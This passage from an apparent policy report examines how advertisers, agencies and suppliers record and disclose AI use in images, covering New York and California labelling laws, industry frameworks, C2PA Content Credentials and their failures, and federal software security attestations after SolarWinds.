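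A later WFA survey on labelling, *Global brands call for clearer consensus on AI labelling as usage accelerates* (2 April 2026), covers 27 multinationals, 78% of which were using AI in consumer-facing marketing. Ninety-one percent would label a synthetic human in a central role, and 4% would label a decorative background. Only 18% of the companies using AI in this way, or about four, had generated a fully synthetic human. The samples are small and differ between surveys, so the figures can't show whether clients have become better informed since 2024.

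Many clients start from a template. In July 2025 the Association of National Advertisers (ANA), which represents American advertisers, issued an "AI rider", terms to attach to agency contracts. AdExchanger's *Inside The ANA’s New Legal Gen AI Template For Advertisers And Agencies* describes its main terms. An agency must tell the client when it uses AI for any work output, must not pass off AI work as human, and must have people oversee it. The agency must be open about how its AI models were trained and which outside tools it uses. The client accepts that AI-generated work may contain errors. The rider bans "high-risk uses" of AI but leaves the client and agency to define some of them.

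The disclosure term counteracts the incentive the New York statute gives clients not to know. An agency that follows the term will tell the shoe brand about the runner, and the brand will then have actual knowledge and must add the label. A client that wanted to remain ignorant would have to delete the term, and the deletion itself might look like a deliberate attempt to avoid finding out.

Chris Wlach, a lawyer who represents agencies, argues in *AI Speeds Things Up — for Lawyers to Slow Them Down Again* that the rider is too long. He complains that it runs to more than 3,000 words over five pages and adds new intellectual property and indemnity terms for AI to contracts that already have general ones. He thinks human oversight and the unpredictability of AI are "the stuff of sentences, not pages". He is probably right about the indemnities, since an ordinary promise not to infringe copyright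 applies whichever tool made the picture. But an ordinary contract would not usually require the agency to say that the runner is synthetic.

Wlach also remarks that a template from the agencies' side would have favoured agencies, and one agency's terms support this. In Gravity Global's *Artificial Intelligence Addendum*, the agency promises reasonable human review of everything its AI tools produce, but does not warrant that the results will not infringe other people's rights. Venable, the law firm that helped the ANA write its rider, advises clients in its *Advertising Law Tool Kit* (2026) to make the agency obtain consent for other people's material and document those rights, including any use of the material in the agency's own AI tools. This is more practical than either a full warranty or none, because the documentation would help the brand find out what happened if a photographer later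 complained about the coastline, whereas a warranty would only establish whom the brand could sue.

### When the industry thinks a label is needed

In January 2026, the Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), a trade body for digital advertising, published a voluntary framework under which advertisers should disclose material uses of AI. A use is material if it could "mislead a reasonable consumer about what is authentic, factual, or human-created" (IAB, 2026), regardless of how much AI went into the advertisement. A retailer that generates pictures of its furniture from prompts should label them, but a company that photographs a real bottle of supplements and puts it in a generated kitchen doesn't need to label the image.

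Both pictures show the audience a product in a room, so applying the test requires knowing whether anyone photographed the product. Even a test based on the consumer's impression therefore depends on a production record. Under the January version, "advertisers (brand and/or agency)" are responsible for the decision, and agencies are expected to flag AI use to their clients. The "and/or" doesn't specify which company answers for a mistake, so the two have to settle that between themselves.

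The IAB replaced this version on 18 August 2026. Keys (2026), in *IAB updates AI disclosure guidance as regulators tighten rules*, reports that the new version still recommends a label when AI materially affects authenticity, identity or representation. This covers images and videos generated from prompts, synthetic avatars and chatbots that people could mistake for humans. Advertising copy, background music and generic synthetic voices generally don't need a label under the guidance.

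The exemption for voices will soon be a problem. An advertiser that follows the IAB's advice and runs an unlabelled radio advertisement with an invented AI narrator would break California's law once it takes effect. Leaving out the label would also go against the wishes of 96% of the large advertisers in the WFA's April survey, who wanted one on any AI voice that listeners might take for human.

The IAB argues that too many labels would teach people to ignore them and could hurt advertisers. For the second point, it relies on research from New York University's Stern business school, which found that disclosing generative AI cut an advertisement's click-through rate by 31.5%, according to PPC Land's *AI ad labels cut click-through 31.5%* (2026). The click-through rate is the share of viewers who click on an advertisement, so one that drew 1,000 clicks without a label would draw about 685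 from the same number of viewers with one.

How far that figure applies depends on how the researchers made the comparison. If they randomly assigned people to see the same advertisement with or without a label, the label probably caused the drop. If they compared advertisements whose owners chose whether to label them, other differences could explain some of it. Keys reports that in the IAB's own consumer research, 73% of Gen Z and millennial consumers said clear disclosure would make them more likely to buy or make no difference. That sounds more encouraging, but it combines two quite different answers, and what people say about labels may not predict what they click on.

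If labels really do reduce clicks by 31.5%, they may still be justified, because some people may click less after learning something they care about, and the law exists to give them that information. But New York's penalty would be small compared with the advertiser's loss. If a click is worth $1, an advertisement that would have drawn 100,000 clicks loses $31,500 by carrying a label, while the first penalty for omitting it is $1,000.

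### Should the supplier pay?

Lawyers commonly advise clients to protect themselves through their suppliers. Jablon and Malouf (2026), in *New York Started It. California Looks To Be Next*, recommend a searchable inventory of digital assets, and warranties and indemnities from vendors, including influencers. An indemnity adds little protection against New York's penalty, which a brand owes only if it knew about the synthetic runner and chose to leave the label off. It is more useful in California, where a brand may be liable for something its studio concealed, and most useful for larger losses, such as a copyright claim.

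The best argument for indemnities comes from legal scholar Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), which proposed placing the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, because that party then has a reason to avoid it. The studio knows whether it filmed a runner or generated one, and can tell the agency in a sentence. The brand would have to inspect working files or hire an expert to find out. If the studio must pay for a false answer, it has a reason to give a true one, and the brand can save the cost of investigating.

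This works for facts the supplier knows, but not for those it can't discover, such as a generator's training data or whether a stock picture the studio bought as a photograph is AI-generated. If the studio has to pay in those cases, it may raise its prices to cover the risk. Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff refined the idea in 1972 by asking which party is best placed to weigh the cost of an accident against the cost of avoiding it, and then to act. A freelancer who doesn't know that a picture of a coastline will end up on billboards can't weigh those costs, because most of the possible loss depends on how widely the client uses the picture.

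Suppose the illustrator earns $500 for the coastline and signs an uncapped indemnity. The picture turns out to copy a photographer's work, and the brand loses $1 million by scrapping the campaign and settling the claim. The illustrator has promised to cover a loss 2,000 times the fee. If they have $20,000 in savings and no insurance, the brand can recover at most 2% of its loss from the illustrator and must bear the other $980,000, less anything it can recover from the agency or studio.

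The promise also gives the illustrator less reason to be careful than its size suggests. Assume that a thorough search for similar pictures would cost $100 and would cut the chance of the $1 million loss from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000, a reduction of 0.0008. For a party that would bear the whole loss, the search is worth

0.0008 × $1,000,000 = $800

which is well above its cost. For the illustrator, who can lose no more than $20,000, it is worth

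0.0008 × $20,000 = $16

The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. People who can't pay for all the harm they might cause have too little financial reason to prevent it. Most people would still work hard to avoid losing their savings, and an illustrator with a reputation to protect may do the search anyway. But raising the indemnity from $1 million to $10 million would give the illustrator no additional reason to do it.

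Insurance would solve part of the problem if the illustrator could afford it and the policy covered AI-generated work. For most jobs, it would be better for the brand or agency to pay the extra $100 for the search, and for the illustrator to be liable, up to a modest limit, if they gave an untrue account of how they made the picture. The agency, which has more money and can ask to see the working files, could then give the brand the larger indemnity.

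### The four questions

New York law requires an advertiser to make a disclosure to its audience, but it does not require anyone to give the advertiser a record. That duty has to come from a contract, such as the ANA's rider. A studio that has not signed such a contract can say nothing about the runner, which may suit the brand.

A viewer can't check whether an unlabelled performer is real, and viewers who are used to seeing labels may assume that the performer is. The IAB's January framework describes this as an "implied-truth effect". The brand can check more easily if its contract lets it ask for footage, call sheets or an actor's release form, which a real shoot normally produces.

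An advertiser that knowingly omits the label faces a penalty that is trivial for a large brand, unless a court counts each version of an advertisement separately. A supplier that hides a synthetic performer faces whatever remedies its contract provides. If the supplier's false answer keeps the brand from knowing about the performer, the brand may owe no penalty.

An actor who lost the job to the generated runner can complain to the attorney general but can't sue under section 396-b, which creates no private right of action. California gives private parties somewhat more recourse. ArentFox Schiff expects SB 1050 to make private lawsuits possible, and a court can order a platform to take the advertisement down. But a private person who sues under the state's unfair competition law must have lost money or property because of the violation, which may be easier to prove for a misled customer than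 for an actor who was never called to audition. Neither law helps the photographer whose picture of a coastline the freelancer copied, because neither requires a label on scenery.

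## C2PA Content Credentials

New York's and California's advertising laws do not require a label on the AI-generated coastline in the shoe advertisement, but the picture file could record where the picture came from. Content Credentials are signed records of a media file's history, usually stored inside the file. The format comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a standards body that Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and three other organisations founded in 2021. The IAB's framework for advertisers relies on this format for machine-readable labels.

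The camera or editing program writes most of a file's Content Credentials while it works. But the credentials cover only participating tools, and many programs and websites remove them from files.

### What a manifest contains

The basic unit is a manifest, a package of data about one version of one file. As C2PA (2025) explains, a camera or program builds it in roughly this order:

1. It writes *assertions*, which are statements about the file. Every manifest needs one assertion listing actions, such as "created" or "edited", and another that ties the manifest to the file with a hash. Others can identify the camera or mark the content as AI-generated.
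2. It lists the assertions in a *claim*.
3. It signs the claim with a private key.
4. It stores the assertions, claim and signature together as the manifest, normally inside the file.

When another C2PA program edits the file, it keeps the old manifest, adds a new one and records the earlier file as an *ingredient*. An ingredient can be a *parent* (the file the editor started from), a *component* (something placed inside the new file) or an *input* (other material that helped to make the new file, such as a prompt). The program also checks each ingredient's credentials and records the result. If the coastline's data was already damaged when the studio imported it, the agency could see this from that record months later.

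To read the history, someone opens the file in a validator, which may be a website or part of another program. The validator recomputes the hash, checks the signature and looks up the signer's certificate. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) distinguishes a "valid" result, which means nobody has altered the data, from a "trusted" one, which also means the signer is on C2PA's trust list.

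"Trusted" is an unfortunate word for this because validation does not establish whether the assertions are true, as C2PA's own explanation makes clear. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) describes the signature as assurance that the signed information is accurate, which is more than C2PA promises.

### Hard and soft bindings

The hash in a manifest is a *hard binding*. It detects tampering well but is poor at tracking a picture across the internet, because websites shrink and recompress nearly every image.

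A *soft binding* still works after small changes to the picture. It can be a watermark, which hides an identifying number in the pixels, or a fingerprint, which software calculates from the picture without adding anything. To make one simple kind of fingerprint, software shrinks the picture to a grid of 8 × 8 grey squares and writes 1 for every square brighter than the average and 0 for the rest. A resized copy gives nearly the same 64 digits, so software can find the original by searching for a stored fingerprint that differs in only a few digits.

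A fingerprint search can match the wrong image. If the freelancer's image generator produced forty similar coastlines, the search might return the record for one the client never used. C2PA recommends that a person review any credentials found by fingerprint. Watermarks have a different weakness. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) reports that detection errors increase if too many tools watermark the same file, which can happen in a long supply chain.

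Both kinds of soft binding only help someone look up a manifest, so a copy has to exist in an online repository. C2PA doesn't run a central one. A studio that wants its records to survive has to use software that stores them in a repository, and that repository must still be online when a dispute begins.

### One picture from camera to platform

Suppose every company involved in the shoe advertisement uses tools that support Content Credentials, and the brand posts the agency's finished picture on a social platform.

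| Stage | What the new manifest records | What a validator shows |
|---|---|---|
| Camera capture | Camera, time, "created" | Trusted; a photograph with no recorded edits |
| Generative edit | Photograph as parent, coastline as component, AI extension | Trusted; a photograph combined with AI-generated material |
| Agency export | Studio's file as parent, headline, resizing | Trusted; the same history with two more edits |
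| Upload to a platform that supports credentials | Agency's file as parent, recompression | Trusted; the full history |
| Upload to a platform that removes them | Nothing | No Content Credentials found |

At the third stage, the brand can see that part of the scenery came from an image generator, and which one, although no contract had told it this and it has never heard of the freelancer. Embedded records are attractive in a supply chain mainly because they carry information from a distant tier to the client without every company in between having to retype it.

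Suppose the agency uses an old layout program that doesn't support credentials. If the program discards the manifest, the brand's validator finds nothing, just as it would for a file that never had one. If the program copies the old manifest into the new file unchanged, the hash no longer matches the picture and the validator reports a failure, so the brand can at least see that the file was changed.

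In a third case, which is harder to notice, the agency's program discards the manifest and the brand's own image library later signs a new one for the bare file. The validator shows "trusted" again, but the recorded history now begins at the brand's library and omits the AI-generated coastline, even though nobody has lied. C2PA accepts that provenance may be incomplete in this way and says people can still trust such a file based on its latest signer. That may be reasonable when a news agency signs a photograph it has checked, but a marketing manager who sees the same result on an advertisement could easily conclude, wrongly, that the picture involves no AI.

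The studio's copy would still have the whole record. A client can therefore take the fairly easy precaution of requiring every tier to deliver its original export and keep a copy, so that someone can work backwards from the point where the data disappeared. C2PA similarly advises users to work from the original exported file and avoid screenshots.

### Who signs

The name on a credential usually belongs to a company that makes cameras or software. Under C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, hardware or software produces the signature on behalf of the holder of the signing certificate. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists* explains that the authorities on the main trust list issue those certificates to products that have passed C2PA's tests. So if the studio's retoucher exports the picture from an Adobe program, the validator may show Adobe's name, even though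 Adobe has not approved the picture and probably doesn't know it exists.

A manifest can contain a person's name that no one has verified. Nikon cameras, for instance, can record the photographer's name along with the date and the camera used. A borrowed camera would presumably still record its owner's name. In Bovens's terms, a product signature identifies the tool but not the actor who is accountable to the forum.

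The Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG), a separate body, has written an extension, *Identity Assertion*, to fill this gap. It lets a named person or organisation use their own credential to sign a list of the assertions in a manifest, independently of the product's signature. The freelancer could sign the statement that an image generator created the coastline, and the generator's maker would sign the whole manifest. A client would then know which tool made the picture and who had signed the statement about its use.

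The freelancer has to do this before the program signs the manifest, so an agency can't fill in missing names afterwards. The signature also has a rather broad meaning under CAWG's *Identity Assertion*, generally that the named actor authorised producing the file or actively took part in it. A studio's owner could sign every picture without having seen most of them. The signature may therefore be enough to decide whom to pay or sue, but not to identify the retoucher who extended the beach.

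### What a missing credential means

C2PA's advice to treat files without credentials "cautiously" would, taken literally, apply to almost every picture. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) better describes a manifest as evidence when it is present and "silent when absent". A photograph may lack credentials because the camera was made in 2015 or somebody took a screenshot. An AI-generated picture may lack them for the same reasons, or because its maker wanted to hide something.

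*From Forensics to Ecosystems* points out that, to deter people from removing credentials, a checker would have to treat their absence as suspicious, and this works only if honest photographs carry them too. Some invented numbers show how much depends on this. Suppose that 20% of the pictures offered to a client are AI-generated and that dishonest suppliers strip the credentials from all of them. If only 1% of real photographs have credentials, the chance that a picture without any is AI-generated is

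0.20 / (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.99) ≈ 20.2%

which is practically the same as before anyone looked. If 95% of real photographs had them, the chance would be

0.20 / (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.05) ≈ 83%

Even then, one accusation in six would be false. The accused would include people with old cameras and people who had removed the data for their own safety.

Content Credentials are nowhere near 95% coverage across the internet, but a single client might reach that level among its own suppliers. If a brand requires every photograph to arrive with camera credentials, a file without them breaches the contract whether or not AI was involved, and the brand can ask for the original instead of guessing what the missing credentials mean.

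Credentials that list no AI use don't prove that a picture was made without AI, because a photographer can photograph a screen showing an AI-generated image. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* tries to detect this by checking that the subject was three-dimensional. Anyone can also paste the Content Credentials "Cr" icon onto a picture, so a client needs to check the data and not just look for the icon.

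### Adoption in late 2026

C2PA opened its conformance programme for products in June 2025. By 14 May 2026, the latest date for which its guidance gives a figure, 54 products from 31 companies had passed. More than 120 other companies had expressed interest, and there was a queue. The Content Authenticity Initiative, which Adobe started to promote the format, claims over 6,000 members in *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026*. A client can evidently infer little from a supplier's membership about whether the supplier's files will pass as "trusted".

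It is also uncertain how much passing C2PA's programme means. C2PA says the programme gives buyers an independent signal that a product follows the standard. But in a security analysis, *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) object that the programme relies largely on companies' own reports and does not examine a product's source code or how it functions. For products outside the programme, C2PA suggests asking the vendor to demonstrate how credentials survive the client's real workflow, and a cautious client would ask the same for products that have passed.

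Before the programme existed, validators used an interim trust list, which C2PA froze on 1 January 2026. Older certificates still work until they expire, and C2PA says anything signed while they were valid will always count as valid under the old rules. But C2PA also encourages validators to show when a file relies on the older list. An agency may therefore see different results for two genuine photographs only because one studio had updated its software and the other had not.

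Leica sold the first consumer camera with Content Credentials in October 2023. Google's Pixel 10 phone has since brought them to a much larger market. Canon (2026) began offering a system for news organisations in May, initially for two camera models in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Sony's service for photographers covered still images but not video as of December 2026. Outside the media, Government Communications' *Content Credentials* announced a UK government trial in October.

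Apple has chosen its own system. On the iPhone 18 Pro, announced in September 2026, users can turn on a mode in which the camera sensor signs the raw picture. Apple's servers can later turn this into a viewable "Reference Image", which shows what the sensor captured even if the owner has edited the ordinary photograph. According to Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, every Reference Image carries the same Apple signature. The studio could use one to prove that a real runner stood in front of the camera, but the image would contain no information about the coastline, which somebody added later.

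Credentials remain very rare on ordinary websites. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, regularly collects images from the web to see what data they contain. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* reports that 15 of 6,845 images, or 0.22%, had a manifest in July 2026. Four of the 15 came from IPTC's own website. Thirteen of the manifests were valid, one had an expired certificate, and one had a hash that no longer matched the picture, which typically happens when a delivery service recompresses an image.

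### What platforms do with credentials

A platform can preserve a file's credentials, show viewers a label based on them, or do neither. In October 2025 the Washington Post made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it had credentials and posted it on eight social platforms. *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) reports that all eight removed the data. Only YouTube told viewers anything, in a description they had to click to open. The test used only one video, but the consistent result suggests that the platforms were removing the data routinely.

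Larger tests have measured how often platforms label AI-generated posts. For *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, an audit published in March 2026, journalists at Indicator, a publication about digital deception, posted more than 200 AI-generated images and videos on five platforms. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67% of them, YouTube about half, TikTok about a third and Instagram 15 out of 105. Indicator's earlier audit, in October 2025, found correct labels on 169 of 516 posts, or about 33%. Every platform except Instagram improved between the two audits.

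Some of the failures began with the AI tools. Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee, but Indicator found no Content Credentials on pictures from its AI service. Meta AI uses an older kind of metadata, which LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not recognise, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media*. Pinterest read the credentials on OpenAI's images but not those on Google's, although both companies use C2PA. Users can also remove the data by accident. Indicator found that saving a video on a laptop before uploading it was enough to strip the data.

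A platform that reads credentials correctly may still not label the shoe advertisement. YouTube adds a notice automatically when valid credentials indicate that AI made the *entire* video, and a filmed runner in front of a generated coast wouldn't meet that condition. A label may warn viewers, but a photographer who recognises the coastline needs a record of which tool generated it and when. That information was gone on all eight platforms in the Washington Post's test.

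### Nikon's revoked certificates

In late August 2025 Nikon released a firmware update that added Content Credentials to its Z6 III camera. Within days a photographer, Adam Horshack, found a fault that let the camera sign pictures it had not taken. He later had the camera sign an AI-generated image of a pug flying an aeroplane. Nikon suspended the service and told users it would invalidate every certificate it had issued since the launch.

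That decision also affected photographers who had done nothing wrong. Nikon told them that their credentials "are no longer valid and cannot be used as proof of provenance", as quoted in PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). It is hard to see what else Nikon could have done, because the fault had existed since the service began, so there was no safe earlier period, and nobody could tell an honest signature from a forged one by examining it.

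Revoking the certificates did not make validators reject the pictures, because the available tools did not check for revocation by default. When Horshack forced them to check, his image failed, as it should have. heise online's *Photo news* also reported that other checking sites still accepted falsified images. In 2026 Golaszewski and colleagues retested one of the forgeries. Adobe's validator reported the signature as valid, another conforming validator reported it as invalid, and neither indicated that Nikon had revoked the certificate.

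A photographer could therefore lose the proof for a genuine picture while a forger's picture still passed verification on some websites. A studio that had promised its client photographs with valid credentials could not have kept that promise, through no fault of its own. It would have needed ordinary evidence, such as the raw files and the runner's release form.

Credentials can also fail with age. Golaszewski and colleagues describe an image from the Arizona Secretary of State's trial of C2PA. The image passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. C2PA addresses this with a trusted timestamp, a signed statement from an outside service that the file existed at a certain time. This can keep a credential valid after its certificate expires. But the researchers found that an attacker could replace a timestamp without detection.

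They conclude that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for high-stakes uses such as journalism or legal evidence. That seems right for a court case in which one side has a motive to forge. But most of their attacks require an intent to deceive, and a studio and an agency that work together every month are more likely to lose a manifest than to fake one. An imperfect record is still much better than an email from last spring for finding out which file contains the coastline.

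### Marking duties in Europe and California

C2PA's standard is voluntary, but the European Union and California now require the makers of AI tools to mark what their tools produce, including scenery.

In Europe the duty comes from Article 50(2) of the AI Act. Lawmakers changed the compliance dates in the summer. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), AI systems placed on the market from 2 August 2026 had to comply immediately, while older ones had until 2 December. Other parts of Article 50 did not get the extension, including the rules for "deployers", the people and companies that use AI systems professionally. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that deployers must disclose deepfakes and AI-generated text on matters of public interest.

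California's rules come from the AI Transparency Act (SB 942), which a later law, AB 853, delayed and extended. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) describes the duties that began on 2 August 2026, and the California Legislature's *California Assembly Bill 853* sets out those still to come.

| | EU AI Act, Article 50 | California AI Transparency Act |
|---|---|---|
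| Who must mark content | Providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text | Providers of image, video or audio systems with over a million monthly users |
| What they must do | Mark outputs in a machine-readable format | Embed a hidden disclosure, offer a visible one and provide a free detection tool |
| In force | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for older systems | 2 August 2026 |
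| Later stages | None for marking | Large platforms must detect provenance data from 1 January 2027; makers of new cameras must offer a hidden disclosure from 2028 |
| Penalty | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $5,000 per violation |

The source for the European penalty is FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, and the source for the Californian one is Recording Law's *California AI Laws and Regulation (2026)*. Neither law names C2PA, so a toolmaker could comply with a suitable watermark instead.

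These duties fall mainly on toolmakers, which suits an AI-use record well because a few large companies can mark billions of pictures more reliably than millions of freelancers can fill in forms. But California's law doesn't cover image generators with fewer than a million users, and neither law requires retouchers to keep the toolmaker's mark intact through every export.

An agency could still owe a disclosure under the EU's AI Act, which counts a picture as a deepfake if it resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. A picture of an unidentified beach might not qualify, but the same picture under the headline "Tested on the cliffs of Cornwall" quite possibly would. In that case, the credentials could help the agency discover the problem before publishing.

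From January, California will require large platforms to make information about AI use "conspicuously available", which would be hard to do if they deleted it on upload. The rule could therefore change the results of tests like the Washington Post's.

### Privacy and pressure to identify oneself

A government can find a witness using the same kind of record that a client uses to find a contractor. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* points out that C2PA, in its own study of possible harms, accepts that people could lose control of personal information and that its system could be used to suppress speech. World Privacy Forum adds that people may trust a file less if it lacks credentials. People who leave out data for safety may therefore lose credibility.

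The C2PA standard has several safeguards. It is opt-in, and it strongly encourages toolmakers to let creators choose which data to include. A later editor can redact an assertion, but the manifest must then record that something was removed. The core standard doesn't cover identity, which is one reason a product's signature doesn't name the contractor.

These safeguards are weaker when someone else chooses the software. In a hypothetical scenario from WITNESS's *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, which Masnick describes on the technology site Techdirt, a documentary filmmaker's distributors require her to use C2PA software. She gives her name, email address and country when she installs the program. Later she wants to send reporters footage of corporate wrongdoing anonymously, but the program attaches her account details by default through the CAWG extension, even though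 she has not used AI.

Her distributors' requirement is the kind of contract term that would make credentials useful to an advertiser. Once a client puts that term in a flow-down clause, the freelancer has to follow a standard that the client was free to decline.

Some of C2PA's technical weaknesses come from trying to protect privacy. Google's Pixel 10 Pro leaves a photograph's location outside the hash so that the owner can remove it. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the location in one photograph, and a conforming validator displayed the false location without a warning. C2PA also made checks for revoked certificates optional because its permitted method, which involves asking the issuer online about a certificate, raised privacy concerns. The researchers argue that a downloadable list of revoked certificates would be both more private and safer. If they are right, C2PA could have protected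 privacy better without accepting a security problem like Nikon's.

Gregory, who has worked on photo and video verification apps for human rights work and journalism, praises Apple for not tying trust in a picture to the photographer's identity. That design is clearly better for witnesses, but a brand whose image contains a copied coastline needs the contractor's name. Commercial suppliers could meet both needs by keeping two versions of the file. The client's archive would hold the version with the contractor's signed identity, and the published version would redact the identity but keep the AI history. A photographer whose work was copied could then learn from the published file that AI was involved and ask a court for the contractor's name.

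### The four questions

A contractor has to give a client Content Credentials only if their contract requires it. Makers of AI tools in Europe and California must mark AI-generated output for the public's benefit, and from January large platforms in California must check for provenance data that follows a widely used standard.

The recipient can check a signature in seconds and for free, which is an improvement on a "no AI used" form. The check can't establish whether the assertions are true or what happened in tools that recorded nothing. Two validators may also disagree, so a client should agree with its suppliers on whose result they will accept.

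A toolmaker that doesn't mark its output risks a fine, but C2PA's system has no equivalent penalty for a freelancer who removes the data. The client would have to rely on the contract. When the technology failed in Nikon's case, the photographers lost their proof and Nikon apologised.

Content Credentials give the photographer whose coastline the freelancer copied better prospects than the advertising laws do, at least if the advertisement appears online. The photographer could download it and read its history without anyone's permission. If a platform has removed the history, they could upload the picture to each toolmaker's free detection tool, which California requires, and a surviving watermark might identify the generator. By law, those tools report on the AI system, not the person who used it. The billboard carries no metadata, so the photographer would have to photograph it and hope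 that a watermark survived the printing.

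## Software suppliers' security attestations

In 2020, hackers hid malicious code in Orion, a network-management program from the Texas company SolarWinds. They had broken into the server that builds Orion from its source code. During each build, their malware replaced one source file with a doctored version, then restored the original. SolarWinds signed the result and sent it out as an ordinary update, which up to 18,000 customers installed. The hackers, who worked for Russian intelligence according to the US government, used the compromised update to break into nine federal agencies.

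SolarWinds' signature on the update was genuine, but customers couldn't tell from it that someone had tampered with the file before SolarWinds signed it. Software buyers have since asked for other records of how suppliers work: a form signed by an executive, a list of a program's components, and a statement signed by the build system. Most of these records concern security, not AI, but buyers have used them for longer than AI-use records, so there is more evidence about what happens when one is false.

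### A form for the chief executive

The breach helped prompt President Biden's executive order on cybersecurity in May 2021, according to CyberScoop's *OMB rescinds ‘burdensome’ Biden-era secure software memo*. In September 2022 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) turned part of the order into a purchasing rule. Its memorandum M-22-18, *Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain* (Young, 2022), required agencies to obtain a self-attestation from a software producer before using its product. A common form for all agencies followed in March 2024, according to Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026).

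The General Services Administration, a federal purchasing agency, issued its own copy of the form, GSA's *Secure Software Development Attestation* (2024). The chief executive, or an employee with authority to bind the company, had to state that "to the best of my knowledge" the company consistently did four things:

1. It built its software in secure environments, with protections such as multi-factor authentication and continuous monitoring.
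2. It made a good-faith effort to keep its source code, and any code from other companies, trustworthy.
3. It kept provenance for all of this code "to the greatest extent feasible".
4. It checked for security flaws before each release and let outsiders report them.

The signer also promised to notify agencies if the company stopped doing any of this. Until then, the form covered future versions of the product. Netflix's guide contains no similar requirement to correct a report that has become false.

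A supplier that couldn't attest to a practice had to explain how it was managing the risk and submit a plan for fixing the problem. The agency could then use the software with OMB's permission. This gave the supplier an alternative to lying, but its lawyers may have been reluctant to put a security weakness in writing.

"Good-faith" and "feasible" are vague enough that a company with mediocre security could probably have signed sincerely. The form didn't require any evidence, although agencies could ask for some separately. A supplier could submit an accredited assessor's report instead of a signature, which would have given the agency much more information.

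### The withdrawal in January 2026

OMB withdrew the requirement on 23 January 2026 in memorandum M-26-05, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*. In it, OMB's new director, Vought (2026), called the attestation process "unproven and burdensome" and wrote that it "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments". He also criticised the old policy for ignoring insecure hardware. The Trump administration had already dropped a plan to write the form into the general federal purchasing rules, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026).

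Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware, and must have policies for checking that both are secure. They may keep using the form, and may also contractually require suppliers to provide a list of components on request. But each agency now decides for itself, and in *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026), Morrison Foerster expects this to create more uncertainty for companies that sell to the government.

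Several people who had worked on the policy objected. According to Cybersecurity Dive, Allan Friedman, a former adviser at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), wrote that the form was meant for agencies without the resources to design their own approach, and was supposed to spare suppliers "dozens of unique requirements". Lipner made a similar argument in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, written on behalf of SAFECode, an industry group he directs. He didn't find the form especially burdensome, and his main concern had been that it covered too few practices.

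The government estimated that completing the form took three hours and 20 minutes. If a supplier sold to 24 agencies and each one replaced the common form with its own version of the same length, the supplier would spend

24 × 3⅓ = 80 hours

on forms, or two working weeks. That is the cost Friedman and Lipner wanted to avoid. The common form hadn't entirely avoided it, though. Ari Schwartz of the law firm Venable told Cybersecurity Dive that some agencies sent additional questions anyway, and that some wanted attestations for products "well past their end of life", which no honest supplier could give.

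Vought's complaint was that the process was "unproven" and "burdensome", and the first criticism is fairer. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of suppliers that signed the form with suppliers that didn't, and it was in use for less than two years. The second is harder to justify by the paperwork alone, but James Lewis, a former government official, thought that suppliers' fear of liability for false statements "was the real burden".

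Nicholas Leiserson, who worked on cyber policy in the Biden White House, described the form as a "backstop" that made it easier to bring a claim against a supplier that didn't keep its promises. A software executive quoted in *SBOM Regs Rolled Back* complained about the same effect, saying that M-22-18 put a "liability target" on producers. Whether this was unfair depends on what the supplier could control. A software company can find out whether its own build server requires multi-factor authentication, and for code it got from others, the form called only for reasonable efforts. The form therefore assigned liability more sensibly than a contract that holds an illustrator responsible for an image generator's training data.

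### Lists of components

A software bill of materials, or SBOM, is a list of the components in a program, the components inside those components, and so on. Most programs contain a lot of code that their makers didn't write. When someone discovers a flaw in a widely used component, a customer with an SBOM can search it for the component's name instead of asking each supplier.

In July 2026, CISA and agencies from many other countries updated their description of what the list should contain. Under CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), the list should include each component's name, version, producer, licence and hash, and show which components depend on which. It should also state who made it, when and with what tool, and carry a digital signature. The 2021 version of the document covered only top-level dependencies, but the new one has no such limit.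 If a component isn't on the list, a customer should be able to conclude that a flaw in it doesn't affect them.

A supplier that leaves a field empty should say whether it doesn't know the answer or is withholding it. This is a good rule for AI-use records too. An agency that writes "unknown" about a freelancer's tools tells the brand something useful, whereas a blank could mean that nobody used AI, nobody asked, or somebody preferred not to answer.

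A signed SBOM can still be wrong. CISA's minimum elements don't cover an SBOM's accuracy or completeness, but CISA suggests that recipients use scanning tools to look for components the supplier left out. Customers can check part of an SBOM without the supplier's help because they have the finished program, whereas a brand that receives a flattened image can't inspect its components in the same way.

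### What a build system can sign

An SBOM lists what is in a program but doesn't record how the program was built. The swapped file in Orion would not have shown up as a new component. Build provenance is meant to fill this gap with a signed statement, which the build system creates automatically, of how a particular file was built.

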